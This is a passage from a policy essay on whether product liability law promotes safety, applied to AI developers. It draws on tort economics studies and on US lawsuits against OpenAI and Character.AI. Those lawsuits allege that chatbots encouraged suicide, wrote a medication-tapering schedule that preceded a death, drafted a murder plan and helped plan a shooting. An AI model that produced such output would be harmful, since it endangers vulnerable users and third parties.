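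Patents track safety investment more closely than injury counts do, because a company has to pay for research before it has anything to patent. But they do not show how much the company spent, and they miss most of what an AI developer would do to make a model safer, such as testing it longer or delaying a release.

The larger problem is that Galasso and Luo studied the effect of public alarm, and lawsuits were at most one part of it. Patients who had received too much radiation could sue, but hospitals also had to reassure worried patients. Their appendix shows that press coverage peaked in 2010 and that the US Food and Drug Administration began taking much longer to approve these devices. A manufacturer might have developed a safer scanner for any of these reasons. The study is therefore only weak evidence that liability leads companies to invest in safety, though it is good evidence that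 they do so when a danger becomes notorious.

### Does liability add anything to reputation and regulation?

The scanner case illustrates a general objection to product liability. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that companies already have two other reasons to make safe products, so only the additional safety that liability produces should count as its benefit.

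Besides liability, the market and regulation also give companies reasons to make their products safe. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's US car sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a government study later attributed this to driver error. Regulation covers cars, medicines, aircraft and many household goods. Both pressures are likely to be stronger for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators pay more attention to them.

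Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers and regulators would fail to demand some useful precautions. A shield on a lawnmower might stop stones from flying out, but customers may not understand its value and regulators may not require it. The prospect of a lawsuit could then persuade the manufacturer to add one. They also point out that a court, like customers and regulators, may overlook the shield because nobody has good information about how many injuries it would prevent.

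Product liability lawsuits became much more common in the United States during the 1970s and 1980s, so accidents should have fallen if the lawsuits made products much safer. The legal scholar George Priest found no visible effect on accident rates, though his figures included many accidents that had nothing to do with defective products. Studies of small aircraft and a childhood vaccine also found no measurable improvement in safety.

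In a more detailed study of cars, John Graham analysed US motor vehicle deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found no measurable benefit from liability. He also examined five safety issues, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank and the introduction of airbags and seat belts. In these cases, carmakers responded mainly to regulators and to the threat to their reputations. Graham judged that liability was never necessary for an improvement but probably made some happen sooner.

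Polinsky and Shavell weigh these doubtful benefits against the cost of litigation. Across the US tort system, victims receive only about 46 cents of each dollar that defendants pay, and the rest goes to other costs, mostly legal fees. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is often not worth having for widely sold products.

Rubin and Shepherd go further and argue that liability can increase deaths. They studied accidental deaths other than those on the roads and estimate that the limits US states placed on tort claims between 1981 and 2000 led to about 24,000 fewer deaths. They argue that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, so people buy more of them. But deaths rose after states changed the rule that a defendant must pay in full even if the victim's insurer has already covered the loss. As with Priest's figures, many of the deaths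 may have involved no product or possible defendant.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that Polinsky and Shavell draw firm conclusions from a few weak studies. They also argue that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, because an aircraft maker must prevent crashes to sell any planes and a vaccine maker has few alternative designs. Their most important objection is that the studies measure what happened when courts moved from negligence towards stricter product liability, and don't show how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all.

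They also doubt that reputation and regulation would work as well without lawsuits, since journalists and regulators may learn about a danger from a lawsuit. Markets can also react slowly. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them.

Goldberg and Zipursky cite one study based on interviews with executives of large firms, published in 1983 by George Eads and Peter Reuter. It found that product liability influenced design more than regulation or concern for reputation did, but that the executives often could not tell what changes the law required. Polinsky and Shavell had left such studies out because they do not measure accidents. That is a fair reason when asking whether products became safer, but interviews are some of the more direct evidence of whether liability changes what companies do, even if executives' accounts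 of their own motives are not always reliable.

In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, a reply to their critics, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) deny that they want to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They add that the critics cite no study finding that product liability reduced accidents and do not discuss its costs.

Nobody in the exchange produced good evidence that stricter product liability reduced injuries, which weakens the case for expecting it to make AI much safer. But a worthwhile effect could easily be undetectable in national accident figures. If an industry's products were involved in 40,000 deaths a year, a 1% reduction would save 400 lives and would be almost impossible to distinguish from the effects of changes in the weather, the economy or drinking habits. Frakes and Gruber later made the comparison with no liability that Goldberg and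 Zipursky said was missing, but only for doctors. They found that liability changed behaviour and cost money, and that any benefit to patients was too small to detect, which gives some support to each side.

### Which conditions AI meets

The evidence that liability saves lives is strongest for workplaces and roads. A workplace injury has an obvious defendant, and insurance normally covers the cost. Large employers also have enough injuries that an insurer can reward them for improving their safety. After a car crash, it is usually clear who was driving.

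Everyday AI failures meet the first condition, frequent harm. Agents that delete the wrong files or give bad medical advice can produce enough complaints for a developer to see a pattern and estimate what the next claim will cost. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital network may happen once or never, so developers and insurers have little experience from which to estimate its cost.

How easily victims can trace the harm varies more. Someone whose own assistant deletes their files knows which product did it, and the service may have kept a log, but someone harmed by a stranger's agent has no such log and may never sue. Polinsky and Shavell warn that reputation also works badly as an incentive when harm is hard to trace or takes years to appear, so the market is unlikely to make up for the missing lawsuits.

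The largest developers can pay for ordinary injuries, but a start-up or a volunteer who publishes an agent program may not be able to.

AI differs most from the workplace model in its insurance. Insurers learned to price workplace risks from many years of injuries in factories that changed slowly. AI developers replace their models every few months, and one model's clean record is limited evidence about a more capable successor. Unless premiums reflect a developer's precautions, insurance could weaken the developer's incentive to take them, as it seems to have weakened drivers' incentive to drive carefully.

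Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning nevertheless supports liability more strongly for some AI harms than for most consumer products. They are sceptical of liability mainly where regulation is strong and the victims are customers. They think it is easier to justify when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill. The same reasoning applies to strangers harmed by an AI agent, particularly while AI regulation is weak. Liability probably adds the most when those strangers can identify the developer and the developer can afford to pay them.

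## Whether liability slowed or stopped new products

A company may also drop a product that would have done more good than harm because it fears having to pay damages. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) tested this by comparing what large US manufacturers paid for liability in the 1980s with what they spent on research and development. Research spending rose with liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, but fell when they were very high. At the average level of liability cost, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%.

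The effect was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing processes. That makes sense if companies were worried about claims over defective designs, because only changing the product fixes a bad design.

These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A company that does a lot of research launches unfamiliar products, which may attract more claims. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, accepts that causality is hard to sort out but reports that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs relative to sales. He takes this as a sign that courts dislike novel technology, and concludes that liability often blocks inventions that would have prevented accidents. Total research spending can't show whether liability stopped a particular product, because spending may rise even as a company abandons that product.

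A simple model explains why liability can push in both directions. In Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, a company compares a new product with its existing one:

gain from the new product = (b_new − b_old) − (r_new − r_old) × H

Here b is the profit before liability, r is the chance that the product injures someone, and H is the expected cost of claims after an injury. Suppose a new product would earn $3 million more than the old one before liability but is two percentage points more likely to injure someone. If H is $100 million, the extra liability is $2 million and the company launches the product. If H doubles, the extra liability is $4 million and the company keeps the old one. If the new product were instead two points safer, doubling H would add $2 million to the gain from switching to it. The company would launch the riskier product at either level of H if it earned an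 extra $50 million, so liability mostly affects products that are only slightly more profitable than the ones they replace.

### Malpractice caps and medical devices

Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that patenting of medical instruments fell by about 14% in US states that capped non-economic damages between 1985 and 2005. This suggests that liability does not simply discourage invention, in which case caps should have increased it.

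Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make their work safer, such as monitoring equipment. A cap reduces that fear, so doctors buy fewer of these devices and inventors have less reason to develop them. The pattern fits this explanation, as the fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, negligible in dentistry, and absent among patents for non-medical measuring instruments. The number of most frequently cited patents did not fall, so the caps may have harmed patients less than a 14% fall would imply.

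A similar effect is plausible in AI. A hospital that has to pay for its AI system's mistakes will pay more for a system that makes fewer of them, even if nobody can sue the developer.

Lawsuits against the manufacturer itself seem to discourage new products more. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied leading medical device companies and found that after a lawsuit, both the defendant and other companies selling the same type of device introduced fewer new products. They found no slowdown in patenting and no decline in other categories, so the companies apparently kept inventing but became more reluctant to launch products of the type involved in the lawsuit.

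People who worry that liability discourages innovation usually point to particular products. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball observes that innovative technologies often have limited exposure to lawsuits, and gives COVID vaccines and rocket launches as examples. Nuclear power, whose liability Congress capped, also fits. But governments tend to protect products they already want, so these examples don't show what would have happened without the protection. Three older American cases give a better idea.

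### Medical implants

In the 1980s Vitek made the leading US jaw joint implant. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont, which earned a few thousand dollars in total from these sales. The implants began to fragment inside patients, and in June 1990 Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which could still pay. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

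US courts generally don't hold a supplier of raw materials liable unless the material itself is defective, and DuPont had long told device makers to rely on their own medical judgement. DuPont was sued anyway, so it stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped in 1992, during a similar wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others required buyers to promise to cover the supplier's legal costs and to prove that they could afford to.

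Why didn't the suppliers just charge more? In the model that Galasso and Luo use, the keenest buyer will pay 1 for a unit of material, and at a price of p a share 1 − p of buyers will purchase it. If each unit brings an expected liability cost of l, the supplier's profit is:

(p − l)(1 − p)

If the supplier's liability per sale is l, its most profitable price is (1 + l)/2. With no liability, it charges 0.5 and sells to half the buyers. If l is 0.5, it charges 0.75 and sells to a quarter of them. Once l reaches 1, no buyer will pay enough to cover the liability, so the supplier leaves the market. The real suppliers lost almost nothing by leaving, because their revenue from implants was only about 0.005% of their revenue from other polymer markets.

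The lawsuits concerned jaw and breast implants, but after 1990 patenting of other implants, such as heart valves and hip joints, fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. A shortage of materials could explain the fall, but so could patients' fear of implants in general or implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. To separate these explanations, Galasso and Luo compared US implant makers with foreign ones, which faced the same American patients and courts but could buy materials abroad more easily. US companies' patenting fell even relative to theirs, which suggests that the shortage of materials was the main cause. The suppliers' own polymer research did not decline.

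The lost devices were worth an estimated $4.1 billion a year at least, though this figure does not subtract the cost of any injuries they would have caused.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers from liability if they take no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. The delay makes it hard to be sure that the act caused the recovery.

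### Childhood vaccines

Vaccine manufacturers controlled the design of their product, but their sales were also small compared with the claims against them. Lawsuits against the three makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) vaccine rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984 (Kim, Demir and colleagues, *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*, 2023). The 1984 claims came to $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's sales at $2.80 a dose, according to a calculation quoted in Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). Claimants rarely receive the full amount, but insurers have to consider the possibility.

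According to the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985), Wyeth announced in June 1984 that it would stop selling the whooping cough vaccine because of its liability exposure, the cost of litigation and the difficulty of finding insurance. In the same month Squibb-Connaught, which could not find affordable insurance, said it would fill only its existing contracts. That left Lederle as the only distributor. Some of Lederle's batches then failed to meet the company's own requirements, and officials advised doctors to postpone children's fourth and fifth doses. Squibb-Connaught later obtained insurance and returned to the market.

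By 1986 Lederle was charging $11.40 a dose. Manning (1996) estimates that by 1985 the change in liability had left about a million fewer children properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines. Manufacturers also faced rising production costs and far lower sales for vaccines than for drugs. Higher prices are especially harmful for vaccines because each immunised child also protects others. Ramakrishnan worries about strict liability for AI because of this kind of benefit, which the producer isn't paid for.

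In 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, which took full effect in 1988. Injured people claim from a federal fund financed by a tax on each dose, initially $4.56 for DTP. Manufacturers no longer pay for unavoidable injuries, though patients can still sue over injuries caused by a manufacturer's negligence. The Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication, reported that new lawsuits over DTP fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989. Lederle's price for the vaccine, including the tax, fell to 13% below its 1986 level.

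The scheme seems to have done more for existing vaccines than for new ones. Kim and colleagues compared vaccines it covered with vaccines it did not, and found that production of the covered vaccines rose but clinical trials, their measure of innovation, generally did not. When Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for certain other vaccines, production rose three to six times as much as it had under the scheme, and trials increased too. Each comparison rests on only four protected or subsidised vaccines, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, a government that wants new products may achieve more by paying for them than by limiting liability.

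### Light aircraft

US manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1979 and about 1,300 in 1993. AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), a retrospective in an aviation trade publication, says the decline had many causes but that most people put much of the blame on product liability. Planes last for decades, so a manufacturer could face a lawsuit over one it had built in the 1940s. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes, and Piper went bankrupt.

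The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against the manufacturers of small planes more than 18 years old. AVweb's *GARA* lists the Act's exceptions, including one for claims by people on the ground. Cessna and Piper soon returned to the market.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, estimate that the act made an accident about 11% less likely. If the threat of lawsuits had been keeping old planes safe, accidents should have risen. The study used accident records from 1982 to 2003 to compare older planes with newer ones before and after the act. In a 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Tabarrok gives a figure of 13.6% from the published version. Planes that turned 18 in the years after the act showed a similar drop in accidents. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as though Congress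 had passed the law in 1987, the drop disappeared.

A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so Helland and Tabarrok attribute the improvement to owners and pilots, who now bore more of the cost of a crash. Owners retired old planes sooner. Pilots flew much less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. Some of the improvement therefore came from less flying, which is a loss to people who wanted to fly. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell. The estimated drop was implausibly large, at nearly 100%, and Helland and Tabarrok put little weight on it. In the published version, according to Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, both minor and major accidents without mechanical failure fell notably. Pilots have more control over these accidents, which fits the explanation that they took more care.

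The study also can't show whether manufacturers now take less care over new planes because their liability will end after 18 years. Its result is most relevant to AI harms that users can prevent. Someone who could not sue over an AI agent's mistakes might check its work before it sends a payment. But a stranger whose account the agent breaks into has no chance to check its work, just as a person on the ground has no chance to prevent a plane crash.

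### Which AI companies are in DuPont's position?

Liability is most likely to drive a company out of a market when the company earns little from a product but could have to pay for all the harm it causes. If the company also has no control over the design, as with DuPont and the jaw implant, it can't reduce the risk by being more careful and can only stop selling. Galasso and Luo expect similar problems in AI and robotics, where harm is hard to predict and many products come from start-ups that a large claim would bankrupt.

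Cloud hosts, which rent out the computers that AI systems run on, are most like DuPont. They serve every industry, know little about what most customers are building and have plenty of money to pay damages. If courts held them liable for medical agents, for example, a host could refuse those customers and lose little revenue. It would be much less willing to give up AI altogether, because AI is a large part of its business.

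A company that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, resembles DuPont in some ways. It may earn nothing from a business that builds on the model, and that business may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. The company also can't recall the copies, so old ones may stay in use, like an aircraft manufacturer's 50-year-old planes. But it trained the model, so it had a chance to test it and build in safeguards. Liability could lead it to do more testing and add more safeguards, or to stop publishing models. DuPont could refuse to supply implant makers and keep its other customers, but a company that publishes its model's files can't reliably exclude the riskiest users.

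Small toolmakers, such as a volunteer who writes a program that connects AI agents to email accounts, also earn little. Suing them would recover little money, but the cost of defending even a weak claim could make them stop making their tools. If they can't pay damages, victims have a reason to sue a richer company further up the supply chain, as Vitek's patients did.

Unlike DuPont, a developer that sells its own agent by subscription designs the product, can see much of what goes wrong and earns enough to pay for precautions. Withdrawing the agent would mean giving up its main business. The same developer may act more like DuPont when it sells access to its model to a small medical start-up, since it could ban medical uses at little cost. An exemption like the one in the 1998 act would protect a cloud host that only supplies computing power, but it would be much harder to justify for the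 developer, whose model largely determines how the start-up's product behaves.

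## Suing an AI developer in the United States

Most American lawsuits over harm from AI models are against companies that sell their own chatbots to the public. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending against OpenAI alone in June 2026. No jury appears to have returned a verdict in any of them by early December, so the best evidence of what a claim costs a developer comes from settlements and judges' early rulings.

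A defendant usually begins with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the claimant would lose even if all the alleged facts were true. If the judge denies the motion, the two sides exchange evidence. The defendant can then ask the judge to end the case on that evidence (summary judgment), and any remaining claims go to a jury. Suppose a family claims $20 million, a judge is 70% likely to dismiss the claim, and a jury would find for the family half the time. Leaving summary judgment aside, the developer's expected damages are 0.3 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $3 million. If a ruling in someone else's case cuts the chance of dismissal to 40%, expected damages double to $6 million, even if no claimant has yet been awarded damages.

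The most important ruling of this kind so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users converse with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had paid $2.7 billion to license the company's model and had rehired the founders. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed nearly all of her claims to proceed.

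### Product or service

Strict product liability requires a product, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida follows the Second Restatement of Torts, which lists physical objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs as examples of products. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In one case that Conway cited, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. Her product liability claim failed because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content.

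Conway separated the app's design from its content. Garcia objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from design choices like these. She drew on a Florida case against Lyft, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver.

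Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as a sign that courts are extending to chatbots an approach they first used for social media. Courts disagree even about social media. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state allowed product liability claims over particular platform features.

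Under Conway's approach a missing age check is clearly a design choice, but a wrong answer is harder to classify. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 lawsuit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. OpenAI could argue that the schedule was only information, and the parents could reply that ChatGPT was defective because it lacked a safeguard against writing one. Lawyers can describe almost any harmful answer as a design defect in this way, because training and filters determine what a model will say. If courts accept this argument, the exception for content will save developers little money.

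Conway also kept Google in the case. In Florida, a company that makes a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the company takes a substantial part in building it into a product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and supplied computing services the app needed to run. Conway found these allegations sufficient at that stage. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing, partly because its employees had studied the dangers of an earlier model on which Character.AI was allegedly based. A cloud host that rents the same computers to everyone faces less risk of liability, since Conway stressed that Google had tailored its services to this customer.

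### Duty

A negligence claim also requires a duty of care. In Florida a defendant generally has no duty to prevent someone's suicide unless it has taken custody or control of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia's lawyers argued that control over the app should count, but Conway found no authority for that. She instead found a duty because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk to others by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. Most developers publish accounts of their models' risks, so on this reasoning they would struggle to deny a duty to their own users.

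OpenAI is contesting whether it owed a duty in cases where a user attacked other people. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and the widow of one of them sued OpenAI in May 2026. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports her allegation that the accused student, who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She argues that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A survivor filed a separate federal suit in August, according to Sutton's (2026) *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's defence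 in either case.

OpenAI made the argument in more detail on December 7, 2026, in lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, quotes OpenAI as denying that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court created that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), largely because of the close relationship between therapist and patient.

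A judge could agree with OpenAI about this and still let the claims proceed. The duty to warn concerns a danger somebody else created, whereas Conway's reasoning concerns a danger the developer created by releasing its product. Claimants will therefore do better if they can show that ChatGPT helped with an attack than if they can show only that OpenAI failed to report one. If courts did impose a duty to warn, developers would have to pay staff to review alarming conversations and decide when to call the police, and users would lose some privacy.

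### Carelessness and defects

The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o into a week. This allegation helps their case because few jurors could say whether a model's training was adequate, but jurors can understand that a company planned tests and then cut them short. The parents would still have to show that longer testing would have revealed the problem and that OpenAI would then have fixed it. OpenAI denies that its testing was inadequate. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

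Records can also help a developer defend itself. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The claimants can answer that OpenAI banned the shooter's account in June 2025 without telling the police, and that she later used a second account. A developer that expects lawsuits has an extra reason to favour safeguards that leave a record, such as refusals and crisis messages, which may not be the ones that prevent the most harm.

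Warnings are a cheaper way to reduce liability. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Judge Conway let this claim proceed without requiring evidence that Garcia usually read warnings. A prominent notice to parents would have cost the company almost nothing and made the claim harder to bring.

Claimants can also use a competitor's safeguard as evidence that a safer design was possible, so each improvement by one developer makes the others easier to sue. A developer might hesitate to improve its own product if claimants could treat the change as an admission. Federal courts don't allow claimants to use a defendant's later improvements to prove that the earlier product was defective. California's courts do allow it in strict liability claims. The state's Supreme Court reasoned in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that a mass producer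 would not risk more injuries and lawsuits just to avoid creating evidence.

### Suicide, crime and causation

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. Conway accepted, as she had to at that stage, that the app's design had made the harmful conversations possible. A jury would have heard more about other possible causes. Sewell's therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and had attributed his problems to social media without knowing that he used Character.AI.

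Lawyers seem to be choosing cases with this difficulty in mind. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that has brought many of the suits, announced one in October over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. It emphasised that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation had found no family or emotional cause. If suits can succeed only in cases like this one, developers will not pay for most of the harm their chatbots do to people who were already unwell, who may be the most at risk.

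When the immediate cause is another person's crime, the claimant generally has to show that the crime was foreseeable. The widow's complaint in the Florida State case, quoted by CyberScoop, argues that the accused man's questions "cumulatively" gave reason for concern and that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a substantial factor in the shooting. Questions that look harmless individually may look alarming when read together after an attack. OpenAI can reply that it had millions of other conversations to monitor, and that the attack would have happened anyway because anyone on campus could have told the accused man when the student union was busy.

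Plaintiffs can argue causation more easily if the model did more of the planning. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a November 2026 lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him. California also bars defendants from claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

### Section 230 and free speech

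Two defences could end a claim however careless the developer was. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from being held liable as the publisher of information someone else provided. Social networks have used it to defeat many claims over their users' posts. It suits chatbots less well because the company's own model writes the answers. According to Semafor, Altman told senators in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework." Stan writes that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots, but Conway did not rule on it. The defence might still succeed where a model mainly repeated someone else's web page.

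The second defence is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that it barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, as a beer vendor had been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech. In her view, speech expresses something, and the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model do so. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its moderation to an AI system.

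This part of the ruling may not last. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the analysis cursory and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that Conway limited her conclusion to "this stage", and suspects that defence lawyers took this as an invitation to try again at summary judgment. Defendants have no automatic right to appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case, and the parties settled before any appeals court could consider the question. Other judges can follow the ruling but don't have to.

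The same dispute has come up in the Florida State case, where the widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A clear First Amendment win would probably reduce a developer's expected costs more than a win on duty or causation, because it could defeat most claims about a chatbot's words. It would help less against claims about an AI agent's actions, such as emptying a bank account.

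### Discovery

If a claim survives, each side must hand over relevant documents. This process, called discovery, is expensive and can turn up internal warnings or test results that the developer would rather keep private. Garcia's lawyers obtained messages her son had sent in the minutes before his death. She told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see them because the company claimed they were trade secrets (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*).

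OpenAI was less successful at keeping material confidential in the Tumbler Ridge cases. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered the release of the conversations. According to Faisal's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (2026), the judge found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and she allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing advice on making weapons. A company can lose customers because of this kind of publicity even if it later wins the case.

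Claimants can reuse evidence uncovered in other cases. Many of the California suits against OpenAI are now part of a single coordinated proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and the new suits by Tech Justice Law will probably join it. Coordination saves OpenAI from answering the same questions in separate courts, but it also lets claimants share the cost of experts and evidence, which makes smaller claims worth bringing.

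### Juries, punitive damages and settlement

The closest evidence of how much juries can make a technology company pay comes from social media cases, where Stan puts the verdicts at $375 million. Meta also reached a settlement in August 2026 over teenagers' use of its platforms, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes as a landmark.

Punitive damages could matter more to developers than compensation. To win them in California, a claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The alleged rush to release GPT-4o is most dangerous to OpenAI when a claimant seeks punitive damages, because a jury might conclude that the company knowingly risked users' safety to beat a competitor by a day. Once the $20 million claim in the earlier example has survived the motion to dismiss, the expected compensation is $10 million.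 A 20% chance that a winning family also receives $60 million in punitive damages would add $6 million.

A developer facing those odds would pay up to $16 million to settle, plus the legal fees it would save. It might pay more to avoid discovery or an unfavourable precedent. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available when Duffy reported the agreement in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Florida court dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

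The defendants know what the settlement cost them, but other developers have to guess. Those developers have learned that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss and that Google preferred to settle, but not whether a jury would have blamed the app or how much it would have awarded. This uncertainty weakens their incentive to invest in safety, unless they assume the worst.

### Lawsuits by states

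State attorneys general can avoid several of these obstacles. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and released successive models with too little safety testing. They warn of agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

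These are largely consumer protection claims, not torts. A state can usually seek a penalty for a misleading statement without proving that it caused a particular death, so the disputes over duty, suicide and third-party crime matter much less. The penalties can add up quickly if a court counts each misled consumer separately. Stan reports that the penalties in Florida's case could reach billions of dollars, and that the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. An executive who might have to pay personally has a stronger reason to delay a risky launch than one who expects the company to pay.

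However, a deception claim gives a developer a weaker incentive to make its product safer, because the developer can reduce its exposure by promising less in its advertising and leaving the model as it is. The claims about data and testing put more pressure on the developer to change its conduct.

### What developers changed after being sued

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in late September 2025, about a month after the Raine suit. Parents can limit how a teenager uses the service and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The suit may have accelerated this work, but OpenAI had said in early August, before the suit, that it was already developing better ways to detect distress. OpenAI also faced other pressure that September. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, demanded information from OpenAI, Character.AI and other chatbot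 companies, and Garcia and other parents testified in the Senate.

Character.AI made a more expensive change in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, the main thing the app offered them. The announcement came a year after Garcia sued, five months after Conway's ruling and more than two months before the settlement. Duffy quotes the company as acknowledging "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology. The regulator's inquiry and the Senate hearing had taken place the month before, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots.

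A company gives up revenue when it withdraws a feature, so the withdrawal is better evidence of safety investment than a new settings page. The sequence of events fits the theory that liability changed the company's behaviour once the claim looked likely to succeed, but it fits equally well with an attempt to get ahead of new legislation. The two explanations are hard to separate because Garcia's lawsuit also helped draw the attention of journalists and senators, much as Goldberg and Zipursky argued that lawsuits do. Character.AI might have made the change without paying any damages, but it is less likely to have done so without the lawsuit.

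Securities filings are weaker evidence. A company that wants to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic does, must tell investors about the main risks to its business, which for an AI developer include lawsuits over what its models do. Such a warning shows that the company's lawyers take the risk seriously. But it also protects the company against shareholders' claims that they weren't warned, so the company has reason to include it even if it spends nothing more on safety.

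## Strict product liability for software in the European Union

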